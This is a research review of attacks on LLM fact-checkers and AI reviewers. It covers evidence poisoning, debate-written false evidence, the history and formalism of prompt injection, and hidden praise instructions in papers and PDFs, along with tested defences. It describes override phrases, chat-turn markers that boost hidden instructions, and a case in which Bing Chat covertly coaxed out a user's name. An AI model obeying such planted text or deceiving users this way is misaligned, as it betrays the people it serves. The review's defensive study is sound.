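The planted text may not have caused all of the inversions. A language model can answer differently on a second run, and the test included only claims that the checker had got right the first time. The rates for restated claims, roughly 15% to 20% on DEFAME and InFact, set an upper limit on this effect. PoisonedRAG's rate is also uncertain. On DEFAME, it is 33.5% in He and colleagues' main results and 25.2% in a later comparison that appears to use the same settings.

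The choice of model made a large difference. Fact2Fiction's success at 1% fell to 24.4% when DEFAME ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and to 25.5% on DeepSeek-V3, only 3 to 4 points above PoisonedRAG. A better model also helps the attacker. The success rate rose to 50.9% when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the false evidence and the checker ran on GPT-4o-mini.

All these tests added the documents directly to a fixed collection. On the open web, an attacker would have to get a search engine to index the documents and rank them highly, which the tests did not measure.

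### What a published justification gives away

Fact-checkers publish justifications so that readers can judge the verdict for themselves. To estimate how much these justifications help an attacker, He and colleagues removed one part of Fact2Fiction at a time.

| Version of the attack | DEFAME, 1% | InFact, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4% | 46.0% | 63.6% | 59.9% |
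| False answers ignore the justification | 40.9% | 43.4% | 59.9% | 53.3% |
| Documents spread evenly over the questions | 34.6% | 33.6% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| Claim used in place of guessed queries | 39.4% | 43.4% | 49.4% | 47.8% |

With only about eight documents, the attacker benefited most from using the justification to learn which questions mattered. Without that information, success on InFact fell by 12.4 points, to slightly below PoisonedRAG's rate. With 66 documents, the attacker could cover every question, and guessing the search queries mattered more. Aiming the false answers at the checker's reasoning, the most elaborate use of the justification, added only 1.5 to 6.6 points in these tests. Each reduced version still used the justification in one of the two ways, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker would lose if a checker published no justification.

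The survey by Liu and colleagues treats attacks guided by justifications as a separate type, but withholding justifications would not stop poisoning, because the ADMIT attack by Wu and colleagues works without contacting the target. The attacker searches the web for genuine evidence against the desired verdict and gives it to a private fact-checker. A language model then writes a false passage meant to explain this evidence away, and revises it up to 50 times until the private checker changes its verdict. The attacker puts likely search queries in front of the passage, as in Fact2Fiction.

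Wu and colleagues planted one to five passages per claim in four fact-checking collections, two of which held 5.4 million texts. With five passages planted, the checker gave the attacker's chosen verdict 86% of the time when it read five texts and 75% when it read ten, on average across 11 models. The 75% figure is more informative because at least half of the ten texts had to be genuine. A single planted passage among ten texts changed between 21% and 48% of GPT-4o's verdicts, depending on the collection.

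The averages may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues chose claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from genuine evidence, then used the same claims for the other ten models without checking that those models also judged them correctly.

### Why a planted instruction did worse

Fact2Fiction's comparison includes a simple prompt injection, a planted text that names the claim and tells the model which verdict to give. It inverted 12.8% to 22.3% of verdicts on DEFAME and InFact across all four poisoning rates, from 1% to 8%. Planted text that restated or denied the claim did about as well, at 14.6% to 19.7%. On the simple checker, the prompt injection did better, inverting 34.7% to 40.0% of verdicts.

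He and colleagues attribute the weak results to retrieval, since an instruction doesn't resemble the evidence that the system searches for. This explanation fits InFact, where the instruction supplied only 16% to 18% of the retrieved text, but not DEFAME, where it supplied 43% to 46% and still achieved little.

A more likely explanation is that DEFAME summarises its search results before it gives a verdict. An instruction about the verdict is irrelevant at that stage, so the summary may leave it out. The simple checker has no such step. Extra copies with identical wording also add little, because they match the same queries. This may be why planting eight times as many copies barely changed the result on DEFAME.

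Wu and colleagues tried to solve the retrieval problem by putting the claim in front of the instruction, but the attack still produced the chosen verdict only 4% to 18% of the time on GPT-4o. Repeating the text can make the attack less effective. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one copy worked on 39% of FEVER claims, but five copies worked on only 14%.

These results apply to one fixed wording, which an attacker could change to make the text more likely to be retrieved and more effective on the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that ordinary queries never returned unoptimised malicious text in any of 11 standard search collections. An attacker could overcome this by matching each text to a query the checker is likely to use, as Fact2Fiction does.

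In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put attack texts straight into the evidence field of four small models, so their results give an idea of how much the wording matters once the text has arrived. A standard injection produced the attacker's chosen verdict 45% to 69% of the time. AutoDAN, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful templates, reached 100% on all four models. But its templates were easy to recognise, and its success fell to 0% against a detector that attaches the suspicious text to a small task with a known answer and checks whether the model still completes the task.

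None of these studies tested an optimised instruction against a checker that runs its own searches. The fixed instruction performed poorly, but it is only one weak attack, so its results don't establish that false evidence is always the better choice for an attacker.

### Filters for planted documents

He et al. tried three defences against Fact2Fiction. One rewords the claim before checking it, so that the planted text matches the searches less closely. Another divides the search results into two groups by meaning and removes the group whose texts are more alike, on the theory that machine-written fakes resemble one another. The table gives attack success rates when 1% of the documents are planted.

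| Attack and checker | No defence | Claim reworded | Tight group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, DEFAME | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| Fact2Fiction, DEFAME | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, InFact | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| Fact2Fiction, InFact | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |

Rewording the claim had little effect, although the attacker had prepared for the original wording. Removing the tight group cut Fact2Fiction's success by about 40%, a better result than He and colleagues suggest when they call current defences "ineffective". PoisonedRAG's success fell further, probably because its texts all begin with the same claim, while Fact2Fiction's answer different questions. Even with this filter, nearly half of the verdicts under Fact2Fiction were still wrong in some way. The filter may have caused some of these errors by discarding genuine evidence, but the test included no unattacked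 claims that would reveal this problem.

The third defence looks for text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording. It can catch random strings of characters, but Fact2Fiction's passages are ordinary prose, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of genuine documents.

RAGDefender, a filter that groups documents by their vocabulary and similarity, also did much worse against fluent false evidence than against cruder attacks. Its reported detection rate had been 94%, but *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) measured only 27% to 38% on false evidence that a language model had written to fit each claim.

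GLAD, a newly proposed filter, is based on the assumption that genuine documents agree with one another and planted ones stand out. This is the opposite of the assumption behind removing tight groups. The checker retrieves 20 sentences, and GLAD gives each a suspicion score. Half of the score reflects how far the sentence's meaning is from that of the other 19, and half how unusual its vocabulary is. GLAD then drops the ten most suspicious sentences. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences.

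GLAD's figure should be compared with 50%, the share of planted evidence that a filter would remove on average by dropping ten of the 20 at random. Qazi and colleagues poisoned only the evidence used to train the checker and left the evidence for the test claims clean. Their results show that GLAD can protect a checker's training, but not how well it would work on a live search. It could fail badly there if most of the retrieved text were planted, because a filter that removes whatever disagrees with the rest might then remove the truth. In the attack on DEFAME, Fact2Fiction's passages made up about 65% of the retrieved evidence.

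*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, also concludes that current defences are insufficient against attacks that need only one document or that work on many different queries. Similar wording is at best an indirect sign of a fake, and a checker might do better to examine where documents come from. *GPE* (2026) provides a test for this, with adjustable amounts of poisoned evidence and a graph that links claims and documents to their sources. The graph shows researchers when apparently separate pieces of evidence depend on one source.

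### False evidence written through debate

*Debate to Deceive* introduces an attack in which two copies of a language model argue about a claim. One defends the correct verdict and the other the verdict the attacker wants. The debate has four stages, from basic facts to a closing summary, and the attacker uses the second debater's summary as false evidence. The debate is meant to expose weak arguments before the evidence reaches the target.

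At each stage, a debater chooses to rely on logic, emotion or credibility. The program raises the probability of styles that do better than average:

new probability of style *k* = old probability × exp(*η* × *δ*<sub>k</sub>) ÷ *Z*

Here *δ*<sub>k</sub> is how much better the style is expected to do than the debater's average, *η* sets the size of the adjustment, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the three styles start out equally likely, *η* is 1, and logic has an advantage of 0.5 while the others have none. The probability of choosing logic then rises from 33% to 45%.

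Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for both debaters and the target. The attack produced the chosen verdict in 98.8% of trials. In a check of 487 trials, the model gave the attacker's verdict 23.5% of the time without any evidence. Excluding such trials, the success rate was 99.0%.

But the experiment tests only the second of the two requirements, because the model received the false passage directly. It also received no genuine evidence. A model asked to judge a claim from one passage that argues for a verdict will usually give that verdict, and a person who had to rely on the same passage might too. The test resembles a case where a checker's search finds only planted pages, which could happen with a new story that no reliable source has covered.

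Choosing styles adaptively also helped little. In a separate comparison, the adaptive method succeeded 97.9% of the time, and choosing a style at random succeeded 95.6% of the time. Because the target was so easily fooled, the experiment could hardly show whether one argument was better than another.

### Evidence against what the model already knows

A checker could also reject the planted date if its model learned the dam's real opening date during training. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in seven models.

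They first asked each model about a claim several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if it always gave the same verdict. When the verdict was correct, they gave the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had made by replacing names in genuine evidence or reversing its meaning. When the verdict was wrong, they gave the model the genuine evidence. A good checker should keep its verdict in the first case and change it in the second. The table covers only the confident answers.

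| Model | Kept a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

GPT-4o-mini dropped a correct and confident verdict in about 60% of cases, but accepted a true correction in only about 25%. Evidence that contradicted one of its confident answers was therefore more likely to do harm than good. DeepSeek-V3 resisted false evidence much better, which fits Fact2Fiction's lower success when the checker used DeepSeek-V3. Mistral's high score means less, because the model was confident and correct on only about 5% of the claims.

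A model's accuracy without evidence did not reliably predict its resistance to false evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 87.7% of the claims correctly from memory, more than any other model, but it abandoned nearly half of its confident correct verdicts. Larger models seem to do better within the Llama 3 family. Sun and colleagues combined accuracy and resistance into one score, which was negative for the smallest Llama 3 models and clearly positive for the 70-billion-parameter version.

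A checker can't always favor what it learned in training over the evidence, because people need it most for recent events. Sun and colleagues also tested true claims that the models had first got wrong, all about events after their training. Given genuine evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected 94.8% of its confident errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 28.7%. The study did not include false evidence about these claims, but a model that accepts unfamiliar news so readily would probably accept invented news too.

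As a remedy, they propose comparing how steady the model's answers are with and without the evidence. The checker asks for a verdict several times in each condition and records the probability *p* that the model gives to "True". It then calculates

instability = *H*(average *p*) − average of *H*(*p*)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. If *p* is 0.9 in every run without evidence, the instability is 0. If the evidence makes *p* switch between 0.9 and 0.1 in equal numbers of runs, the average is 0.5 and the instability is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The checker uses the answer from memory only when it is steadier by a set margin, as in this case, and otherwise follows the evidence.

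On Mistral 7B, this raised average accuracy over true and false evidence to 57.1%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. On GPT-4o-mini, the average improved only from 61.1% to 61.3%, and accuracy with false evidence was still 55.4%. The method catches evidence that makes the model's answers vary between runs. If the model accepts a planted document on every run, the instability with evidence is close to zero, and under the rule the checker follows that document.

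## How prompt injection works

False evidence misleads a model that is still doing its assigned job, while prompt injection gives it a different job.

### The first demonstrations

The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when developers were building products on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Riley Goodside posted an example on Twitter of a prompt that directed GPT-3 to translate some text from English into French. The text contained instructions to ignore those directions and give a mocking English phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 did so. It still gave the phrase after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model.

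The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He pointed out that developers were making prompts by joining pieces of text together. A translation service, for example, added the customer's text to the end of a fixed request for a translation. Willison also got GPT-3 to reveal the fixed part. Days later, Twitter users got a recruitment start-up's bot to reveal its instructions, which were to reply with a positive attitude towards remote work.

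Others had noticed the problem earlier. A Twitter user used the phrase "prompt injection" in May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes a private warning about classification tasks that the company sent to OpenAI on 3 May.

### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Two months after Willison's post, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) named the two kinds of attack that attackers had used in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Goal hijacking makes a model output text the attacker chose, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's prompt. Perez and Ribeiro tested both on 35 prompts from OpenAI's examples page, which represented simple applications such as a grammar corrector.

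Perez and Ribeiro report success rates of up to 58.6% for goal hijacking and 23.6% for prompt leaking in their main tests. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. A plain request to print the prompt worked on one prompt in 35 (2.9%), while disguising the request as a spell-check raised this to 23.6%. Putting a row of ten characters between the developer's text and the attack raised goal hijacking from 43.6% to 58.6%. GPT-3 also output a harmless phrase more often (70.0%) than "Kill all humans" (49.3%).

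The most capable version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, was the easiest to hijack. Attacks on it succeeded 58.6% of the time, compared with 30.5% for its predecessor and 13.8% for the smallest model. This may be because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's instructions.

### Instructions from a third party

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing, so the main victim was the developer. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could attack the user instead, by putting instructions in a web page, email or document for somebody else's model to read. They called this indirect prompt injection.

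The team tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers do not display. One page made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Others made it summarise search results wrongly or avoid The New York Times as a source.

Another page contained instructions for Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no method for doing so. In one session, Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and work, then promised access to an exclusive online community through a link that contained the name. Microsoft's filters seemed to cover only the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known attack, but similar text worked when it came from a page.

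Greshake and colleagues also tested attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Instructions in code comments could influence its suggestions but were much less effective inside larger programs. The team's other targets were mock assistants with email and stored notes, an early form of the agents that later studies attacked more systematically.

The experiments show that the attacks were possible. Greshake and colleagues say that many of their prompts worked on the first attempt, but they report no success rates. They also opened the pages directly in the browser, to avoid planting attacks where other people might find them. They therefore did not test whether a search would return the attacker's page, which is the step that limits evidence poisoning.

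Such text has since appeared on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000. They also report that Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

### A formal description

Damianakis and Psounis divide what a model reads, its context, into three parts. A harmless example is a tool that summarises web pages in English:

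| Part of the context | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, *s* | The developer | Summarise web pages in English |
| User message, *u* | The user | Summarise this page about the Tarrow Dam |
| Data, *d* | Anyone | The text of the page |

The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as material to work on. An attacker adds text *x* to the page *d*, in this case a sentence asking any AI that reads it to write in French. The context changes from (*s*, *u*, *d*) to (*s*, *u*, *d* + *x*). The model behaves correctly if it ignores the sentence or mentions that the page contains it. If the summary is in French, the injection has worked.

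A model can respond differently each time, so success is a probability:

success(*x*) = probability that the response to (*s*, *u*, *d* + *x*) does what the attacker wants

If 30 of 100 summaries are in French, the estimate is 30%. The attacker looks for the *x* that makes this probability as high as possible. Nobody can test every option, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> different texts of 50 tokens.

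The same request for French would be legitimate in the user's message. Its source makes it an injection, so a filter that checks only the words can't always detect it. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how AI companies rank the sources. The model's trained-in safety rules come first, followed by the platform's, the developer's and the user's instructions. Web pages, tool outputs and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority. The text in Goodside's French translation example counts as quoted text, since the user supplied it only for translation.

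Attackers can make *x* more effective in several ways. Damianakis and Psounis sort them by the part of the text that the attacker changes:

- the instruction itself, for example by telling the model to drop its earlier ones
- the apparent source, so that the sentence seems to come from the developer
- how easily a person or filter can read the text
- the reason given for obeying
- the situation or role that the text describes
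- the form of answer that it demands

The request for French stays the same throughout. Real attacks usually combine several of these techniques.

### Measuring whether the model switched tasks

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that surveyed attacks on fact-checkers, built a benchmark for prompt injection. Their paper, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, defines an attack as a change to the data that makes an application carry out an injected task instead of its target task. Each task has its own instruction and data. The French summary fits this definition only loosely, because the model still summarises the page. It better fits Damianakis and Psounis's definition, which includes any response that breaks the developer's rules.

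Liu and colleagues used seven tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each served as both target and injected task, which gave 49 combinations. When both tasks were the same type, the researchers chose examples with different correct answers so that they could tell from the response which task the model had done.

They scored each response in two ways:

attack success value = average score of the response against the correct answer to the injected task

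matching rate = average score of the response against the model's own answer when asked to do the injected task directly

Suppose the injected task is to decide whether a film review is positive. The review is negative, but the model would wrongly call it positive even in an ordinary request. If it answers "positive" under attack, the attack success value for that response is 0 because the answer is wrong, but the matching rate is 1 because the model followed the injected instruction and gave its usual answer.

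The table shows how five attacks did on GPT-4:

| What the attacker adds to the data | Average attack success value |
|---|---|
| The injected task and nothing else | 0.62 |
| A special character, such as a line break, and the task | 0.66 |
| A request to ignore earlier instructions, and the task | 0.65 |
| A fake answer to the target task, and the injected task | 0.70 |
| All of these together | 0.75 |

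GPT-4 averaged about 0.76 on the same seven tasks when asked directly, and the combined attack scored almost as high. Even injecting the task with no added tricks reached about four-fifths of that level. The fake answer was the most effective single trick, probably because it made the original task look finished.

Across ten models, the combined attack had an average success value of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and success value. Larger models also do the injected tasks better, which by itself raises the success value, but the correlation between size and matching rate was almost the same. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The sample is small, and all the models are from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since trained newer models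 to resist injection.

The test also made the attack easier. For GPT-4, Liu and colleagues put the developer's instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user message. Models normally follow requests in user messages, so the results are weaker evidence of how models treat instructions in a retrieved document.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A carelessly written program looks up a customer's record by inserting the name a visitor typed, in quotation marks, into a database command. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark and then a command to delete the records, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as a command.

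Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the name separately. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fixes the query's structure before the visitor's text arrives. Nothing in the slot can become a command, so the database doesn't need to detect malicious names.

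Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. One version of GPT-3 already had them, but it still followed instructions in the data. Goodside tried putting the text in quotation marks, following the rules of a data format. Brian Mastenbrook got around this with text that imitated the end of the quotation and a finished translation, then gave new instructions. Unlike a database, which applies fixed rules to a quotation mark, a model treats it as another token to take into account.

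In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought an equivalent of parameterised queries would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build for the language models of the time. Ordinary language has no grammar that reliably separates commands from content, and developers train models to follow instructions.

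Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it risky to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C argues that engineers who know SQL injection may expect a similar fix and trust a product that claims to provide one. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by enforcing a distinction the database already makes between commands and data, but language models make no such distinction.

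David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting on their behalf. In the recruitment example, an applicant gets the system to use its power to approve candidates. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The advice is therefore to limit what the system can do, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

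The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* places both attacks in the same family but concludes that developers must enforce the separation outside the model. The history of SQL injection also shows that a complete fix can take a long time to spread. David C describes SQL injection as rare today, after a decade of breaches, but the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA still called it prevalent in 2024.

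### Could a model learn the difference?

Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *LTBD* (2026) adds four markers around the trusted instruction and the outside data. Each marker is a list of numbers, like a word's embedding, and training adjusts only these lists. The markers are meant to make the model treat everything in the data region as data, even a sentence that looks like an instruction.

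According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), the challenge is to make such labels effective rather than "merely decorative". Research on models' internal activity suggests one reason the labels fail. Damianakis and Psounis report in *AUTOPI* (2026) that models represent injected text written in a user's style as user text, even inside the tags for a tool's output. This confusion predicts whether the attack will succeed.

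Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never make the boundary perfect in current designs. The word "write" has the same embedding in a developer's instruction and on a web page. Later layers of the model add context, so the question is whether they keep the two sources apart. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

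lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the internal patterns from the two sources are. It ranges from 0, when the patterns are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best method would misidentify the source 5% of the time.

For patterns that include context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it, even though the main dispute is whether training could remove it. Their definition of security also misses ordinary injections. It requires a model to make the same decisions about two texts with the same meaning, such as a plain request and an encoded version of it, so a model that obeyed every injection in either form would count as secure.

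Pant and colleagues accept that other designs could avoid the problem. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, or block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions. Alternatively, other software could control which actions are permitted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation as an open research problem and asks whether anyone could build a capable model that provably follows it. For now, researchers commonly believe that developers can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre have said this publicly since late 2025.

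### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. In Liu and colleagues' account, a jailbreaker wants the model to do the task in the prompt, such as explaining how to make a bomb, and changes the wording to get past the refusal. An attacker using prompt injection replaces the task with another one, which may be harmless.

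Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaking by its target, the model's safety training, and injection by its method, overriding the instructions of a developer or user. The French summary is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids French. A user who persuades a model with no system prompt to give dangerous advice has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection, because there were no instructions to override.

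Some of the hidden text that Greshake and colleagues fed to Bing Chat both replaced the user's task and got around the model's content rules. They used the term "prompt injection" for either tactic, so older papers don't always distinguish between the two.

### Three ways to mislead a model

Prompt injection also differs from the attacks on fact-checkers in earlier sections. The page about the Tarrow Dam shows how, if the dam really opened in 1958:

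| Attack | Change to the page | What the summariser does |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the model's reading | Look-alike characters in "1958" | Leaves out the date or gets it wrong |
| Supplies false content | The page gives 1962 | Accurately summarises a false page |
| Adds an instruction | A sentence asks for French | Writes in French |

Perfectly separating instructions from data would prevent only the unwanted French. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about agents, which can obey no outside instruction and still act on false information, for example by including it in the details they pass to a tool.

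The three overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues' fake answer is false content, since it makes the model's task look finished, but its purpose is to get the model to follow an instruction. Greshake and colleagues used an instruction to make Bing Chat falsely deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. They also hid an instruction in Base64, a standard text encoding that a person or simple filter would struggle to read, and Bing Chat decoded and followed it.

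It can also be unclear whether a model has followed an instruction. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Branch and colleagues added a request for a particular label to texts that models had to classify. The request could change the answers of GPT-3, BERT and two models similar to BERT, each tested on 40 examples. BERT was not designed to follow written instructions, so the extra words, including the name of the requested label, may simply have disrupted its classification, as a trigger does.

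Some sentences are hard to classify even when their effect is clear. For example, a page might include the false statement "Official summaries of this article are always in French", which contains no command. One model may write its summary in French because it treats the statement as fact, and another because it treats it as a request. Both summaries would look the same, so the output alone wouldn't show which kind of attack had worked.

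## Hidden instructions in texts that a model is asked to judge

People now ask language models to judge research papers, homework, job applications and program code. The writer usually wants a good result and can hide an instruction in the text asking for one. An attacker who targets a fact-checker has to get a page into its search results, but a model has to read any text it judges. It is hard to tell whether the attack worked, because a model that praises a paper containing a hidden request for praise might have praised it without the request.

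### Requests for praise in research papers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, often before peer review. They used white text or tiny type, which a person would miss but software still extracts from the file. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths a review should praise and trivial weaknesses it could mention.

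Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites. But the search could only find instructions left in the public version of a paper. An author could put the instruction in the copy sent to a conference and delete it before posting the paper.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the author, whereas a trap only needs an instruction that reveals the use of AI, such as a request to review a completely different paper.

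Publishers disagreed about whether reviewers could use AI. Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had banned its 2025 reviewers from using language models, but it still condemned authors who hid requests for praise. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, ICML compared them to authors who offer a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. The 2026 policy of ICLR, another leading conference, classified hidden instructions as research misconduct.

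ICML then used the technique itself, hiding instructions in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference that would subtly change any review a model wrote. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that this exposed hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they weren't supposed to. The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its policy. ICML acknowledges in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the measure is easy to get around, so other reviewers may have escaped notice. ICML's 2026 rules forbid authors to inject prompts but don't penalise hidden text that only detects AI reviewers.

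### Did the hidden requests work?

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) began with a control test. They asked GPT-4o to review two papers that ICLR had rejected, five times each, with and without a hidden request for a purely positive review. The papers averaged 8.3 and 8 out of 10 without the request and 8.7 and 8 with it. Even with the request, the reviews still listed weaknesses. Someone who saw only the scores with the request might have concluded that the attack worked, because a rejected paper had scored 8.7.

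The team later took five instructions from the arXiv papers, tested them in the same two papers as before, and found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's scores. Lin also found that hidden requests for praise changed nothing when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism.

Collu and colleagues then tried to write stronger instructions. They imagined a reviewer who wants to be fair but is short of time, and who uploads the paper to a chatbot and copies much of the answer. The paper's author doesn't know which model the reviewer will use or how they will phrase the request. The author may want to raise the score, stop the model from writing a review, or leave a mark in the review that proves a model wrote it.

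To get realistic requests, the team asked researchers at four European universities what they would type. A professor and three doctoral students replied, with requests ranging from 130 to more than 1,000 words. The main test on GPT-4o used all four requests on 26 rejected papers, with ten repetitions. Tests on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used only two of the papers.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
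|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, no hidden text | 7.93 | 6.40 | 7.23 |
| Average score, hidden request for top marks | 9.79 | 9.39 | 7.78 |
| Average score, model told to act as a favourable reviewer | 9.01 | 8.22 | 8.19 |
| Review contains look-alike letters | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Review mentions an irrelevant theorem | 35% | 99% | 49% |
| Model writes no review | 100% | 100% | 35% |

The last three outcomes are easy to attribute to the hidden text, because they never occurred in reviews of the clean papers. To prevent a review, the team used text that seemed to come from a user in a personal crisis, so the model offered help instead. A version adapted to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 worked in all 40 trials.

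GPT-4o's scores were already generous before the attack, averaging 7.93 for papers that people had rejected. The attack raised that average by 1.86 points, while the same instruction raised Gemini's scores by only 0.55.

Each instruction began with a marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, which makes the hidden text look like part of the reviewer's request. Without the marker, the success rate of the instruction to use look-alike letters on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 0% on one paper and from 95% to 5% on the other. This fits the evidence that models often infer a text's source from its style. However, the team did not repeat this test for the instructions that raised scores. Those instructions were also worded differently from the ones on arXiv, so the marker may not fully explain why their effects differed.

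### Newer models as reviewers

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences, with and without hidden text. They altered a font so that a person would see a copyright notice where the model received an instruction to write only a positive review.

They measured the effect on papers that a model had scored below 8 without the hidden text. The instruction raised a substantial share of these papers to scores that would suggest acceptance, but its effect varied sharply between model families. The wording closely resembled the arXiv instructions that had not affected GPT-4o, so a failed attack on one model is poor evidence that another is safe.

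Some of these increases could be due to chance, because Li and colleagues counted only papers with low first scores, and a model's scores can vary between runs. They reduced this variation by setting the models' randomness to zero, but reviewing each clean paper a second time would show how many scores rise without hidden instructions.

ICLR's scale has no 7, so a small change can also look large. A paper that moves up one step from 6 reaches 8, which Li and colleagues treat as the threshold for promotion.

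### Hidden and visible instructions on a test sheet

Reviews are partly a matter of opinion, so Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, used questions with only one right answer. They made PDF files with multiple-choice or true-or-false questions about sums such as 1 + 2. Above each question, they added a sentence telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer. The sentence was in either white text, which a person wouldn't see, or ordinary black text.

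The table combines their two single-question tests. It shows in how many of its seven attempts each model gave the wrong answer specified in the sentence. Some of these answers, such as "Z", were not among the choices.

| Model | White text | Black text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |

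GPT-4o followed every instruction, even though it answered all the clean questions correctly. Being able to check the answer easily therefore did not protect it. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, usually followed the black text.

DeepSeek-V3 followed the instruction every time when the text was black and never when it was white. The wording was identical, so the white text may not have reached the model. Services read PDFs in different ways, and one that works from an image of the page would miss white letters. Collu and colleagues checked for this problem by asking GPT-4o whether the paper contained hidden text, and it answered yes.

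Gemini 2.5 Flash said that "1 + 2 = 3" was false even when the file contained no instruction. It gave the same answer when a sentence in black text told it to answer "False", so one of its five apparent failures may not be due to the attack.

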